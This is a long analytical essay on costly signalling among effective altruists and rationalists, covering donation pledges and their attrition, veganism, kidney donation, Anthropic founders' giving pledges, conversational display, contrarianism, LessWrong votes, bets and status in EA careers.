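When the standing gained from the pledge is worth between £1,200 and £3,600, the pledge produces a separating equilibrium, and friends can conclude that anyone who has made it cares. Above £3,600, friends learn nothing from it. People who praise the pledge may therefore spoil it as a signal by raising the standing it brings. That standing might also rise, say from £2,500 to £4,000, if a group grows until its members find jobs and flatmates through one another. The committed donor would then be as sincere as before, but friends could no longer tell this from her pledge, because the other man would have made one too.

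Friends who notice this should think less of the pledge, which makes it less attractive to fake. Suppose half the group is committed, and that being thought certain to be committed is worth £5,000, with the value falling in proportion to the likelihood. People who don't pledge get nothing. Uncommitted people will then keep joining until the pledge is worth exactly £3,600, which happens when about 39% of them have pledged and friends think a pledger 72% likely to be committed. Friends still learn something from the pledge, since without it they would have said 50%. But if being thought certain to be committed were worth £8,000, being thought 50% likely would be worth £4,000, so everybody would pledge and friends would learn nothing.

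A malaria charity can buy as many nets with £4,000 from an uncommitted donor as with £4,000 from a committed one. But people who use the pledge to judge character, such as an employer deciding whom to trust with money, lose out when a pledger is uncommitted.

The example also suggests an answer to Hanson. The committed donor cares about strangers, but she would not give £4,000 if nobody knew. She might give a smaller sum in secret, but to give the full amount she needs £1,200 worth of standing to make up the difference between £4,000 and what the good is worth to her. Her pledge therefore depends on signalling, even though signalling is not her only motive. A donor who valued the good at more than £4,000 would give the money in secret. We can't tell from the example how many pledgers are of each kind.

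### Signing and paying

The example so far assumes that everyone who pledges also donates. But signing takes a few minutes, and if nobody checks, the uncommitted man can sign, enjoy £2,500 worth of standing and give nothing. If being found out would lose him that standing and another £5,000 worth of trust, he would be better off not signing only if he expected the chance of discovery to be more than one in three. Giving What We Can encourages pledgers to record their donations but doesn't require it.

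Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that many stop recording them quickly. For people who pledged between 2013 and 2023, the share recording any donation *t* years after pledging was close to

27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ.

The figure is 59% in the first year, 44% in the second, 36% in the third and about 29% after five years, after which it almost stops falling.

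Whitfield surveyed pledgers who had recorded no donations in 2023 to find out how many had given without recording it. Only about 10% answered, and 28 of those 48 said they had given to highly effective charities. He then followed up with 50 people who had not answered. Six reported an amount, which was zero in every case. If the other non-respondents were like those six, only about 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities that year.

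Six people are very few, and two others said they had given but named no amount. But people who have broken a promise are probably less willing to answer questions about it. The 40% figure also depends on everyone who recorded a donation having made it. Most of those who replied to the follow-up said they had too little income or meant to give later.

A newer report, Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, finds that people drop out even faster than Whitfield estimated, but that those who stay give more as time goes on.

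The early decline could be explained by some people signing for status, if their friends see signatures but not payments. It could also be explained by changes in people's lives. The average age at signing is about 30, and people may later have children, lose a job or drift away from the friends who introduced them to the idea. What lapsed pledgers tell others could help distinguish these explanations. People who signed for status have reason to keep calling themselves pledgers around those who admire it, whereas people who lost interest would probably stop mentioning it.

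The people who keep recording their donations are harder to explain as status-seekers. They give about $8,500 a year on average and record it on a personal dashboard that their friends have little reason to look at. There may be fewer of these donors than the figures suggest, because some entries repeat automatically until the donor cancels them.

Whitfield also estimates from surveys that only a third of pledgers' giving happens because of Giving What We Can. This supports self-selection, since it implies that the organisation mostly attracts people who would have given anyway. But they might have done so to impress somebody else, and few people can say with much confidence what they would have given if they had never heard of the pledge.

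People who take a Trial Pledge, which lasts for a limited period, before taking the 10% Pledge are much more likely than other pledgers to keep the 10% Pledge. The trial may get them into the habit of giving, or those who find giving painful may discover this during the trial and go no further. Either way, completing a trial is better evidence of commitment than signing a pledge.

Giving What We Can could test whether having an audience changes how much people give by randomly assigning new pledgers to three groups. The first would keep their pledges private, the second would announce them, and the third would announce them and also let their friends see their donation receipts each year. If pledgers care about status and their friends reward the giving they can see, the third group should give the most, while the second might give little more than the first. A wish to set an example could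 produce the same pattern, so the experiment would also need to vary whether the friends might be persuaded to give.

### Does announcing a pledge weaken it?

*Image vs. Impact*, a post on LessWrong, drew attention to research suggesting that making a goal public can backfire when the goal is part of the kind of person someone wants to be. The usual argument for making a promise in public is that breaking it would be embarrassing. *When Intentions Go Public* reports the experiments, which concerned intentions such as an aspiring lawyer's plan to read law journals regularly. Participants did less about these intentions when other people took notice of them than when others ignored them, both over a week of ordinary life and when they had a chance to act in the laboratory.

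The proposed reason is that recognition gives people a premature sense of being who they want to be. Scientific American's *Should you tell Facebook about your resolutions?* gives the example of a man who tells everyone he is going to run a marathon and posts his training plans. He now has a public image as a marathon runner and may feel he has made progress, although he hasn't run yet.

The effect appeared among people who were strongly committed to the goal and not among the weakly committed. This makes it hard to explain as fakers stopping once they have the credit, since the weakly committed would be more likely to be faking. If the effect applies to the pledge, the donors most at risk are those who most want to be generous.

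By contrast, Cantalupo's *413 Goals & Audience* describes four studies from 2019, with 890 participants, in which people who told a goal to someone they considered higher in status than themselves were more committed to it and more likely to achieve it. These results are compatible with the contrary findings if the effect of sharing a goal depends on who hears it and what they do next. LessWrong members who debated the question similarly argued that smokers may do better after announcing that they are quitting, because their friends can then help.

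A new pledger whose friends congratulate her and never raise the subject again may be less likely to keep her pledge because she told them. She may do better if a donor she respects asks her every January where her money went. But the experiment on everyday life lasted a week and the pledge lasts until retirement, so neither set of studies is a good guide to how many people will keep it. A donor can also easily avoid the risk by setting up a standing order before she tells anyone, so that her giving doesn't depend on staying motivated.

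### Veganism

Veganism is harder to fake than a pledge, which anyone can sign and forget. A vegan's friends and colleagues see what she eats several times a week, so a pretender would have to give up meat most of the time anyway. Holly Elmore uses veganism as her main example in a defence of virtue signals on the EA Forum. Being vegan takes forethought and regular social sacrifices, so it is evidence that a person is conscientious and acts on her beliefs.

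Elmore accepts that the sacrifice itself doesn't help the animals. By the time she wrote the post, she had started eating dairy as part of a moral trade, an agreement in which people with different values each do something the other cares about. She may have been doing more good than before, but other people could no longer see her commitment at a glance. Losing that signal was one of her reasons for writing the post.

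She compares people who refuse to signal virtue with a food company that refuses safety tests because it has nothing to prove. Its biscuits may be safe, but customers can't tell. She thinks evidence of character matters most for projects meant to influence the distant future, because nobody alive today will see how they turn out and donors can't check the thousands of decisions involved in running them.

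But these projects need good judgement as well as good character, and veganism is evidence only of some parts of character. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was a vegan who had promised to give away most of his fortune, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Elmore is right that a signal can be useful without being completely reliable, but people who trust someone with a great deal of money need to know how reliable it is. Veganism is also weaker evidence when all of a person's friends are vegans, because joining them takes little social sacrifice.

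A commenter on Elmore's post raised a more serious objection. During China's Cultural Revolution, chanting slogans with the crowd was easy to fake, while stabbing a "reactionary" professor was a signal that was hard to fake. When people compete to prove their devotion, they may go to greater and greater extremes. By Elmore's standard, a good signal shows character given what the person believes to be good, and a sincere Red Guard could meet that standard. So a group also has to consider how the act affects other people, and veganism does well on that test.

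### Giving away a kidney

Sensible Medicine's *The Ultimate Medical Drama* reports that between a quarter and a half of Americans say in polls that they would give a kidney to a stranger. In 2024, 545 did so, while more than 90,000 people were waiting for one. A quarter of American adults is over 60 million people, so fewer than one in 100,000 of those who say they would donate did so that year. Many would be medically unsuitable and most have probably never looked into it, but the gap shows how little answering a poll commits people to.

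Nobody can fake donating a kidney, but the surgery is about as unpleasant for a donor who doesn't care about the recipient as for one who does. As with the nestlings' begging, the signal works because donors who care get more out of it. Not having donated shows very little. Scott Alexander gave a kidney in 2023, but only after a hospital had turned him down because of a mild obsessive-compulsive disorder that had scarcely troubled him for twenty years. If he had stopped after that rejection, nobody would have known he had tried unless he told them.

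Kidney donation isn't especially effective, which gives effective altruists a reason to be suspicious of it. A kidney gives its recipient roughly five to seven extra years of life. Alexander estimated that a donor could do as much good by giving $5,000 to $10,000 for mosquito nets, and some donors could earn that by working during the weeks they would otherwise spend recovering.

In *My Left Kidney*, Alexander explained why he donated a kidney anyway. He wanted, for once, to do a good thing "that will make people like you more instead of less". He thought it would be wrong to buy admiration with money that could go to people in malarial regions, but he had no other charitable use for a spare kidney. He was also tired of calculation and wanted to do something he could feel entirely good about, for a person who would certainly benefit, without depending on "a giant rickety tower of assumptions".

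One of Alexander's motives was therefore the kind Hanson looks for, except that Alexander didn't hide it. That motive also fits the evidence that people find calculating donors cold. Almost everybody admires kidney donors, including people who would be uneasy about donors who compare charities on a spreadsheet. His other motive doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the donation, since the recipient would be just as well off if he had told nobody. He doesn't say whether he would have donated in secret, and he may not know.

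His argument about money is good but limited. If people are going to give something up to be liked, it is better that they give up something the poor can't use. A kidney meets that condition, though the weeks of recovery may not.

### When frugality stopped being easy to read

When the movement had little money, members could recognise commitment by what people gave up. Somebody who took a low salary and slept on a friend's floor during a conference was probably not motivated by comfort. By 2022 rich donors had made far more money available, and organisers were paying for travel, food and retreats.

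Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, thought the spending was probably very good overall but worried that outsiders often saw it as wasteful and self-serving, which could invite criticism and put off the sort of people the movement wanted. The spending also gave people selfish reasons to be effective altruists, especially longtermists, who give priority to the distant future. Rosenfeld feared that this would encourage motivated reasoning and make everyone more dependent on the judgement of a few grantmakers.

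The second worry is also about signals, as the pledge calculation shows. Suppose a weekend retreat is worth £300 to a student who cares about its subject and £20 to one who doesn't. If each has to spend £100 to get there, only the first goes. If the organisers pay the fare and add a hotel and meals that either student would value at £200, both go, and the organisers learn little from attendance about who cares about the subject.

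A commenter on *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or epistemics*, a post that warned about grift, thought it understated the danger. People who are only after money do better when nobody can tell who is doing real work, so they have reason to keep things confusing. On this view, a group in which half the members are grifters achieves close to nothing, rather than half of what it would without them. That seems too pessimistic for a charity that hands out bed nets, because donors can count the nets, but it is more plausible for research whose value nobody will know for decades.

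Frugality was never a perfect signal of commitment, though. A £100 fare is a nuisance to a student with rich parents but may be impossible for one without, who might stay at home however much she cared. The fare therefore partly sorted people by wealth. When the organisers paid it, they learned less about who was committed, but they also brought in some committed people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

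Defenders of the spending also replied that paying to save time is often more effective. Suppose donors pay £50 for each hour of a researcher's work, and a £30 taxi saves her an hour on the bus. If she works for that hour, the donors are £20 better off. Taking the bus would make her look more devoted but waste the donors' money. An organisation that rewards such sacrifices is encouraging people to do less good.

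But a colleague who just dislikes buses can take the same taxi and give the same reason. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to look at details that the stated reason doesn't cover. Somebody who wants to save time should be willing to pay for a direct flight but not care whether her hotel has a view. She should also make the same choices with her own money, as far as she can afford to.

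### The 80% pledges at Anthropic

Fortune reported in January 2026 that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had just published a letter warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He and Jared Kaplan, another founder, were already interested in philanthropy as doctoral students. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) recounts a car journey they spent discussing how to investigate which causes could do the most good.

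At the price of Anthropic's first public share sale in November, 80% of the founders' stock was worth $112 billion. Giving that away would leave them $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) puts Clark's fortune at $23.3 billion, so he would keep about $4.7 billion. A person who gives a tenth of a £40,000 salary may have to go without a holiday, but Clark would not, so the percentage given is a poor measure of sacrifice. Still, a founder who wanted to leave a fortune to his children or buy political influence would lose a lot by giving, so giving could help to show which founders want those things less.

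The promise itself shows much less. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Without a deadline, a founder could keep the money without announcing it, and critics could not point to a date on which he had broken his word. Many people would notice if he did announce it.

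Other commitments connected with Anthropic are firmer. Faisal reports that the company has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. All shareholders bear that cost, so it is weak evidence of the founders' own generosity. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, which is better evidence of generosity than any promise to give later.

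Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, by up to three to one according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). In the earlier example, the committed pledger values each pound that reaches a charity at 70p, and the uncommitted one values it at 10p. With a three-to-one match, a gift of £1 delivers £4, which is worth £2.80 to her and 40p to him. She would now give without an audience, but he would still need one. A generous match can therefore help identify committed donors while reducing what they give up.

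Anthropic's founders have several audiences. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares while the public was turning against AI. Employees, regulators and charities are also watching, and may admire different things. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Such a gift could help children and please the government, so the gift alone won't show which the founder intended.

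Anyone judging the pledges should decide now what would count for and against them. One measure is how much stock each founder has irrevocably given up by a chosen date, say the end of 2030, and how much of it has reached working charities instead of sitting in a fund. Another is whether the gifts suit Amodei's stated worry about concentrated wealth better than they suit the company's need for goodwill. Giving that continued after journalists had lost interest would be especially informative. The historian Benjamin Soskis, whom AsiaOne quotes, thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", so expectations should start fairly low. But many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the founders are under similar restrictions, a lack of large gifts before then is not evidence against them.

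## Arguments, jargon and contrarian views among rationalists

Rationalists and effective altruists know one another mostly through what they say and write, which costs them less than a pledge to donate. A member may read another's posts for ten years without learning how much that person earns or gives. Anyone who wants admiration in these communities therefore has good reason to argue well, or at least to sound as if they do.

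### Why people compete to speak

In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson ask why people prefer speaking to listening. If conversation were a trade in information, people should compete to listen, because listeners gain information and speakers give it away. Instead they interrupt one another and wait impatiently for their turn to speak. They seldom keep track of who owes whom information. They expect one another to stay on topic, even when someone knows something more useful about another subject, and strangers who meet rarely discuss the most important things they know.

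Hanson said on Conversations with Tyler that speakers are showing off a "backpack of tools and skills". A listener who hears one useful fact gains a little from it, and also learns that the speaker probably has more and would make a good ally. This would explain why remarks have to be relevant. Anyone can memorise an impressive fact, but not one for every turn a conversation might take, so the signal is hard for ignorant people to fake. A forum writer has days to look things up, so a good post is weaker evidence of wide knowledge than a good answer in conversation, though it may show that the writer is diligent.

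Dessalles (2017), in *Language*, gives an evolutionary version of the idea, suggesting that early humans talked to advertise how alert they were. Language looks like a losing strategy, because speakers work to find things out and then tell their competitors. But he suggests that early humans faced a kind of insecurity unknown to other species, which made well-informed companions valuable.

In *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted about 90% of the claims in Simler and Hanson's book but only half of those about conversation. He thinks people do remember who told them something valuable, so a speaker may be earning a favour. In his view, speakers stay on topic because remarks that build on earlier ones are more useful. He adds that people also speak to persuade, to negotiate and to steer the conversation towards what they want to know.

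People may have reason to talk over each other even when they have nothing to gain from showing off. *Conversations* (2025), a game theory paper, models two players who want exactly the same thing. If they take each other's words only literally and each knows how much the other knows, the better-informed player should do all the talking. They do better if they also draw inferences from what the other chooses to reveal, and the best arrangement then usually has both talking at once some of the time. If they are unsure who knows more, both should talk even when they take each other literally.

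Experiments offer some support for each side. Atir, Wald and Epley (2022) found in *Talking with strangers is surprisingly informative* that people are more interested in a conversation when they expect to learn more from it, which supports the ordinary view. But participants learned more than they had expected. People who underestimate how much they could learn will be less interested in listening than they should be, even if they don't want to impress anyone.

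In *Speak Up! Mistaken Beliefs About How Much to Talk in Conversations* (2022), participants thought they should talk less than half the time to be liked by a stranger, but more than half to seem interesting. According to CORDIS's *Talk less to be liked*, a computer then controlled who spoke in seven-minute conversations, randomly giving students between 30% and 70% of the speaking time. Students who spoke more than half the time were better liked. Their own chattiness can't explain this because they didn't choose how much to say, so speaking more does win people over, at least briefly. But speakers can hardly be consciously seeking a benefit they don't expect.

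Speech can also make people seem cleverer. Chicago Booth's *You're Underestimating the Pleasure of Talking to Strangers* reports that employers thought students more intelligent when they heard about their qualifications than when they read about them. This gives speakers a reason to want to be heard, whether or not the impression is accurate.

Callard described a puzzle to Hanson in *The Intellectual vs. The Social*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting. Philosophers argue eagerly in the question period after a talk, then go to dinner together and stop talking philosophy. Display would explain this, since more people are watching during the question period. Hanson, who often explains behaviour as signalling, first suggested a more mundane explanation, that people separate work from leisure. Seeing how eagerly two philosophers argue in a private office in the afternoon would help to decide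 between the two explanations, because that is work without an audience.

A simpler test is whether a speaker is pleased or disappointed when someone else makes her point first.

### Miller's warning

At EA Global in 2016, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who explains wit and kindness as courtship displays, applied the same reasoning to effective altruists. Qualia Computing's *Avoid Runaway Signaling in Effective Altruism* gives a transcript. Miller admired the movement but feared "runaway IQ-signaling", in which bright people compete for status by showing how bright they are and lose interest in who is contributing most. He had seen this happen in many other fields.

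The symptoms he listed include asking first where someone went to school and boasting about taking drugs to concentrate. People also use jargon that nobody can follow without looking it up, and more mathematics than a problem needs. They are equally sceptical about everything because scepticism seems clever, and they fixate on counter-intuitive results. Needlessly complicated thought experiments, such as a trolley problem (about diverting a runaway tram) with twelve tracks, are probably showing off too.

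Miller worried about a similar contest in openness to experience, a personality trait that tends to go with psychedelic drugs, polyamory and liberal or libertarian politics. If members treat all of these as conditions of belonging, they will put off conservatives, including business people with money to give.

Miller also thought that effective altruists looked cold. Ordinary charity relies on touching stories, appealing animals and loyalty to one's own country. People who replace these with calculations of expected value can seem "borderline sociopathic" to outsiders, even if they care about suffering far away in space and time. Miller said he was relying on impressions and had not surveyed anyone. In later experiments, participants thought worse of a donor's character when he asked for statistics before helping a hungry child. This supports Miller's point about coldness, but it doesn't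 show that such donors calculate in order to look clever.

Each of Miller's main symptoms could have a respectable cause. Writing an equation makes an author state her assumptions and lets readers find the step where she went wrong. An equation she needed to reach her answer should already be in her private notes, whereas one added for show should first appear in the version for readers. Equations added for show should also be most common where readers can't follow them. Hanson complained to Cowen that "our audiences are too ignorant", and that people can therefore impress them with stupid things. A writer who wants to look clever to specialists has reason to leave out needless equations, because specialists will recognise them as such.

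Jargon can save time, as when a writer uses "separating equilibrium" instead of describing who sends a signal and who doesn't. Rationalists test whether a term is useful by "tabooing" it, which means making the same point without it. If common words are just as brief and precise, the term is unnecessary. *The many faces of status* (2010) applied this test to "status", a favourite term on LessWrong. The author found 316 uses of it on the site, against 164 of "many worlds", an interpretation of quantum mechanics often discussed there. People who use a term so often as an explanation should be able to replace it easily, but discussions of "high status" and "low status" behaviour tended to get stuck on definitions.

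A writer may use jargon without defining it out of habit or politeness. *Tell Me Something I Do Not Know* explores how observers judge people by the way others speak to them, including how much others explain. Defining a term can imply that readers are ignorant, so a considerate writer might leave the definition out. Refusing to explain the term when a newcomer asks is better evidence that the writer is showing off.

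Counter-intuitive conclusions can be common even if nobody is trying to look clever. Suppose the accepted answer is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, and honest researchers reach the right answer 90% of the time. They will contradict the accepted answer on 14 questions, correctly on 4.5 and mistakenly on 9.5. If they publish all 14 surprises but only a tenth of the 86 confirmations, about 62% of their posts will be counter-intuitive. About two thirds of those counter-intuitive posts will be wrong, so readers have reason to be careful with surprising conclusions whatever the author's motive. One could test whether authors prefer surprises for the credit by asking them to register their questions in advance and then offering to publish every answer anonymously. Authors who want only to inform people should be as willing to submit their surprises as before.

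### Three levels of opinion

In *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010), Scott Alexander applies countersignalling to opinions. He argues that if clever people show off by holding surprising views, even cleverer people may need a way to distinguish themselves from that group.

Alexander's main example is death. A five-year-old can tell you that death is bad. It takes some subtlety to notice that death also has benefits, such as making room for new generations and giving people a reason to get on with things. Mentioning these benefits suggests intelligence, so some people go further and say that death is good, and that anyone who disagrees is thinking like a child. Alexander calls such people contrarians. He places "meta-contrarians" above them. These people feel no need to prove that they are cleverer than a five-year-old but want to distinguish themselves from the contrarians,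 so they say that death is bad.

If Alexander is right, the least and the most intelligent people should tend to agree with each other, and the fairly intelligent should disagree with both. People should also be rudest about people one level below them. He thinks this may be why libertarians are more hostile to liberals than to conservatives, though they disagree with both about equally. He expects the pattern only where the truth is hard to establish, since nobody tries to look clever by saying that 1 + 1 = 3.

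A person's level doesn't show whether they are right. Alexander agrees with the meta-contrarians about death, but he thinks people who dismiss global warming to set themselves apart from those worried about it have moved further from the truth. He advises meta-contrarians to be suspicious when they want to contradict the contrarians, especially if they enjoy it, but he doesn't tell them to give up their opinions, because that would only add a fourth level.

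His evidence is thin. He mentions a survey that put the average IQ on LessWrong at around 145, but says the figure is very unlikely to be right. Showing that the least and most intelligent people agree would not be enough either, because the most intelligent might simply have weighed the arguments better. A better test would give clever readers the same arguments about an unfamiliar question and tell half of them that the subtle answer is popular with undergraduates who want to seem deep. If those readers moved towards the obvious answer, they would be reacting to who holds the subtle view rather than to the arguments.

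Countersignalling also requires other evidence of the quality, and on a forum the only such evidence may be how someone phrases an opinion. One reader of the post, who reported a slightly below-average IQ, asked how to use meta-contrarianism as a social tactic. Another reader advised defending the obvious policy in its opponents' language, and recalled once asking a group whether anyone had tried "blindly throwing lots of money" at schools. Everyone found this wise and sophisticated, though the reader knew less than anybody else there. If the trick is that easy, listeners should eventually stop being impressed.

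Unusual opinions can also be useful. *Narcissistic Contrarianism* points out that someone looking for a scarce resource may do well to search where others don't, as successful oil explorers and investors do, provided that they see something others have missed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kriss On Nerds And Hipsters*, Alexander agrees with the writer Sam Kriss that hipsters help everyone else by discovering things early. For example, somebody had to hear the Beatles in a Liverpool bar and tell people they were good. Those early fans should still like the band once it is famous, and a contrarian who cares about being right should likewise keep an opinion after everyone else has adopted it.

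### Who may claim to know better

Contrarians can also lose standing. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that many people feel an immediate urge, which he called status regulation, to slap down anyone who claims more status than they already have. He doesn't feel this urge himself, and it took him a long time to see why anyone would object to a person of low standing trying to do a lot of good. He came to think many people believe that only someone who already seems important may attempt important things.

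Yudkowsky described a second feeling, anxious underconfidence, a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences. One person who wanted to work at a start-up had programmed in every previous job but thought it would take three months of practice to be ready for an interview like Google's. Yudkowsky suggested trying one interview to see how it went. Another person liked physics but had chosen nursing because success there was certain.

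Yudkowsky thinks these feelings help make "modesty" attractive. By this he means deferring to experts and judging one's chances by how similar people have done, rather than relying on one's own reasoning about the case. Someone who does this may fail, but nobody will call her presumptuous. Yudkowsky noticed that people who aim unusually high are often accused of overconfidence, while people who don't live up to their own record are hardly ever accused of underconfidence. The two mistakes are equally bad as reasoning, so he suspects the critics are concerned with something other than accuracy.

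A commenter replied that overconfidence is more common. If half of a group are 90% sure that a claim is true and the other half are 90% sure that it is false, only half of them are right, so on average they are too confident by 40 percentage points. An outsider can know this without knowing whether the claim is true. The commenter added that people usually gain by seeming sure of themselves, for example in job interviews, and that modesty takes almost monastic discipline. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that people arguing on the internet may be too confident, while the effective altruists he meets in person are too timid.

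Modesty can therefore be a response to evidence about one's own reliability. Treating the same claim differently depending on who makes it can also be reasonable. If one in twenty outsiders who say they have found a mistake in medical research is right, compared with one in four specialists, a reader who can't check the argument should trust the specialist more. The asymmetry Yudkowsky noticed could also arise because overconfident people harm those who rely on them, whereas underconfident people mostly harm themselves.

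But a reader who trusts specialists for this reason should care less about an outsider's standing once she has checked his argument. If she is still annoyed with him after finding that he was right, status regulation is a better explanation. Yudkowsky's test for the modest person is whether she avoids finding out what she can do, even when finding out would take little effort. A private practice exam would make this test more precise, because someone who will take it alone, but not if her friends will hear the result, is afraid of what they will think.

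Yudkowsky also cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which commitment to self-improvement was about three times as good as intelligence at predicting who would join the best forecasters. People who assume they can't beat the experts may therefore miss a chance to learn. But the forecasters could see how often they had been right, and a modest person should want that kind of evidence before trusting her own judgement.

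### Votes on LessWrong

LessWrong makes its members' standing more visible. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, everyone can see the totals, and members with more points can cast votes that count for more.

High totals don't simply reflect how much discussion a post attracts. On the page for LessWrong's *Contrarianism* tag, Alexander's post on meta-contrarians has 383 points and 367 comments. Wei Dai's *How can we get more and better LW contrarians?* has 85 points and 335 comments, and a survey has 72 points and 670 comments. Readers evidently wanted something from a post besides the chance to argue under it. They may have thought Alexander was right, or found him useful, or enjoyed the feeling of having seen through the contrarians. (Such totals are also hard to compare across years, because the number of readers changes.)

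Votes could track accuracy quite well. Suppose 101 readers each vote on whether they think a post is correct, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if they judge independently, but only 60% of the time if everyone copies the first voter. Real readers fall somewhere in between, since they see the vote total and often the author's name, and have read many of the same things. Critical comments help because one reader who finds a mistake can tell the rest, but only those who vote afterwards will benefit.

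To find out whether more accurate posts get more votes, someone would have to collect old posts that made checkable predictions and compare their scores with how the predictions turned out, controlling for the author's fame and the number of readers. Hiding authors' names and vote totals from some readers would show how much reputation influences voters.

Members can't see how others voted, so votes can help test whether members really admire the authors they praise in comments. Votes don't help in judging an author's own motives, because she can see her vote total.

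### The losers' bracket

The LessWrong post *status is the game of the losers bracket* treats all such contests with contempt. It predicts that practically everyone on Forbes's list of the richest people founded a company or inherited money, rather than climbing a company's hierarchy. The author argues that people who have no chance at the top prize compete in a "losers' bracket", where office politics and signalling decide who gets ahead. The author, a former data scientist, ignored their mother's advice to wear a suit to interviews, believing that only applicants who doubted their technical skills would do that.

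In an argument, needless jargon is the equivalent of the suit. If the post is right, people with a proof or a long record of correct forecasts should write more plainly than people with neither.

Commenters doubted that the author had escaped signalling. The post says that attending EA Global would be "super cringe", and one commenter replied that people who really didn't care about status would decide by whether it was worth their time. Others thought casual clothes were just the local dress code, so a bad programmer with good social sense would wear a hoodie and a brilliant one from another country might wear a suit. A former Google engineer who had interviewed perhaps 200 candidates never saw a suit. Another saw one, found it suspicious, and then discovered that the candidate was very good. If nearly every applicant dresses casually, an interviewer learns little from casual clothes.

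The Forbes list is also poor evidence about how to succeed, because it leaves out founders who failed. One commenter argued that most middle managers are probably among the richest tenth of Americans, and that most founders won't be. Another pointed out that people who refuse to climb a ladder often couldn't have climbed it, so observers should be sceptical of them until they have achieved something. Likewise, an unknown writer's plain style doesn't show that she has a proof.

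One commenter suggested that jargon keeps changing because people working on a problem invent terms for it, others pick up the terms to be associated with the work, and the first group then needs new terms to find one another. Signals replace one another in much the same way in Abolhasani and colleagues' simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If this happens on LessWrong, we should see members replace useful terms with synonyms soon after outsiders adopt them. But the commenter conceded that it is hard to tell someone learning the terms to gain status from a beginner who wants to understand the subject.

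### Bets

Rationalists often ask people who make confident claims to bet on them. A bet is a better signal of belief than a confident tone because people who don't believe their own claims lose more money on such bets, on average, than people who do.

Suppose a woman says she is 90% sure of a forecast and offers to pay $100 if she is wrong in return for $25 if she is right. If she means it, she expects to gain

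0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = $12.50.

If she privately thinks the chance is only 60%, she expects to lose

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 25 = $25.

Suppose a rationalist offers to bet $100 against someone else's $25 that a claim is true. The bet breaks even at 80%, so her offer suggests that she is at least that sure. But rationalists admire people who bet. If their admiration is worth $30 to her, whether she wins or loses, she can expect to gain as long as she thinks the chance is above 56%. Making both stakes ten times larger raises that figure to about 78%, so large bets are harder to make for show, at least for people who aren't rich.

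A single bet is evidence of confidence, not of accuracy. Someone who is sincerely 90% sure of things that turn out to be true only 60% of the time will offer these bets and lose an average of $25 on each. After twenty bets she will be down about $500, and her friends will know more about her judgement than they could have learned from her tone.

Refusing a bet is weaker evidence. Someone who refuses may be poor, dislike gambling, or suspect that whoever proposed the bet knows more than they do. Some disagreements are also hard to turn into fair bets, as Hanson and Kel found when they tried to bet on the future of health spending.

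Yudkowsky felt uneasy about speculating that a friend trusted the Bank of Japan because of its high status, and wrote that people should spend most of their time betting with each other instead. The friend later won hundreds of dollars from him in a bet on how soon an AI system would reach a certain benchmark, and both then lost money betting against Donald Trump's election.

Bets also reward people for being right early, which often earns them little status. Before he became an economist, Hanson spent his spare time with Xanadu, a group that was trying to build something like the World Wide Web before it existed. He told 80,000 Hours that its members had foreseen the web but gained little from it personally. If they had bet on it, they would have been paid for being right, but would also have had to settle on a date and on what counted as a web.

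## Jobs, grants and reputation in effective altruism

An effective altruist who loses standing can lose a job or a grant, since the people who hire and fund her often belong to the same community, whereas someone who loses standing on LessWrong may lose only the pleasure of other people's upvotes. A commenter on *Don't optimise for social status within the EA community* points out that status there gives people access to the movement's "considerable connections, influence, and money". Members therefore have the same sort of reason to care about standing as the students in Spence's model have to care about degrees.

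### Admired work and useful work

freedomandutility (2023) warns that status in the community probably doesn't match how much good people do, so anyone who pursues it, even unconsciously, may do less good than they could. A job outside effective altruist organisations may help a great many people but earn little respect within them. In the comments on the post, freedomandutility adds that members give more status to longtermist work than to helping people now, to research than to running an organisation, and to philosophy than to technical research.

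Kerry Vaughan, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), had made a similar complaint on Facebook in 2018. Vaughan wrote that to be cool in the movement, people should keep up with its current consensus, work on the "Hot New Thing" and have philosophical or technical skills. Vaughan argued that this discouraged people from judging the consensus for themselves, drew them into new fields where nobody could tell whether they were succeeding, and made researchers seem more valuable than accountants, event organisers or donors.

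In 2018 the fashionable fields were AI safety, biosecurity and meat grown without animals. Before that, members had tried to fit themselves to research, movement building or earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate, and some felt useless because they couldn't. Vaughan said that official advice had sometimes encouraged this. *The career and the community* (2019) adds that explicit advice competes with "very strong implicit recommendations" that members pick up from one another. For example, by the time an effective altruist political campaign looks promising in some country, everyone who might have run it may have already given up politics for another career.

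Members may change fields because they have learned something, so changes of fashion don't prove Vaughan right. More of them reported relying on earning to give in 2024 than in 2022, with good reason, because the collapse of FTX had removed one of the movement's largest sources of money. If people move to a field because they learn that it matters, those with suitable skills should be the most likely to move, but if they move because others admire it, people with unsuitable skills should move too.

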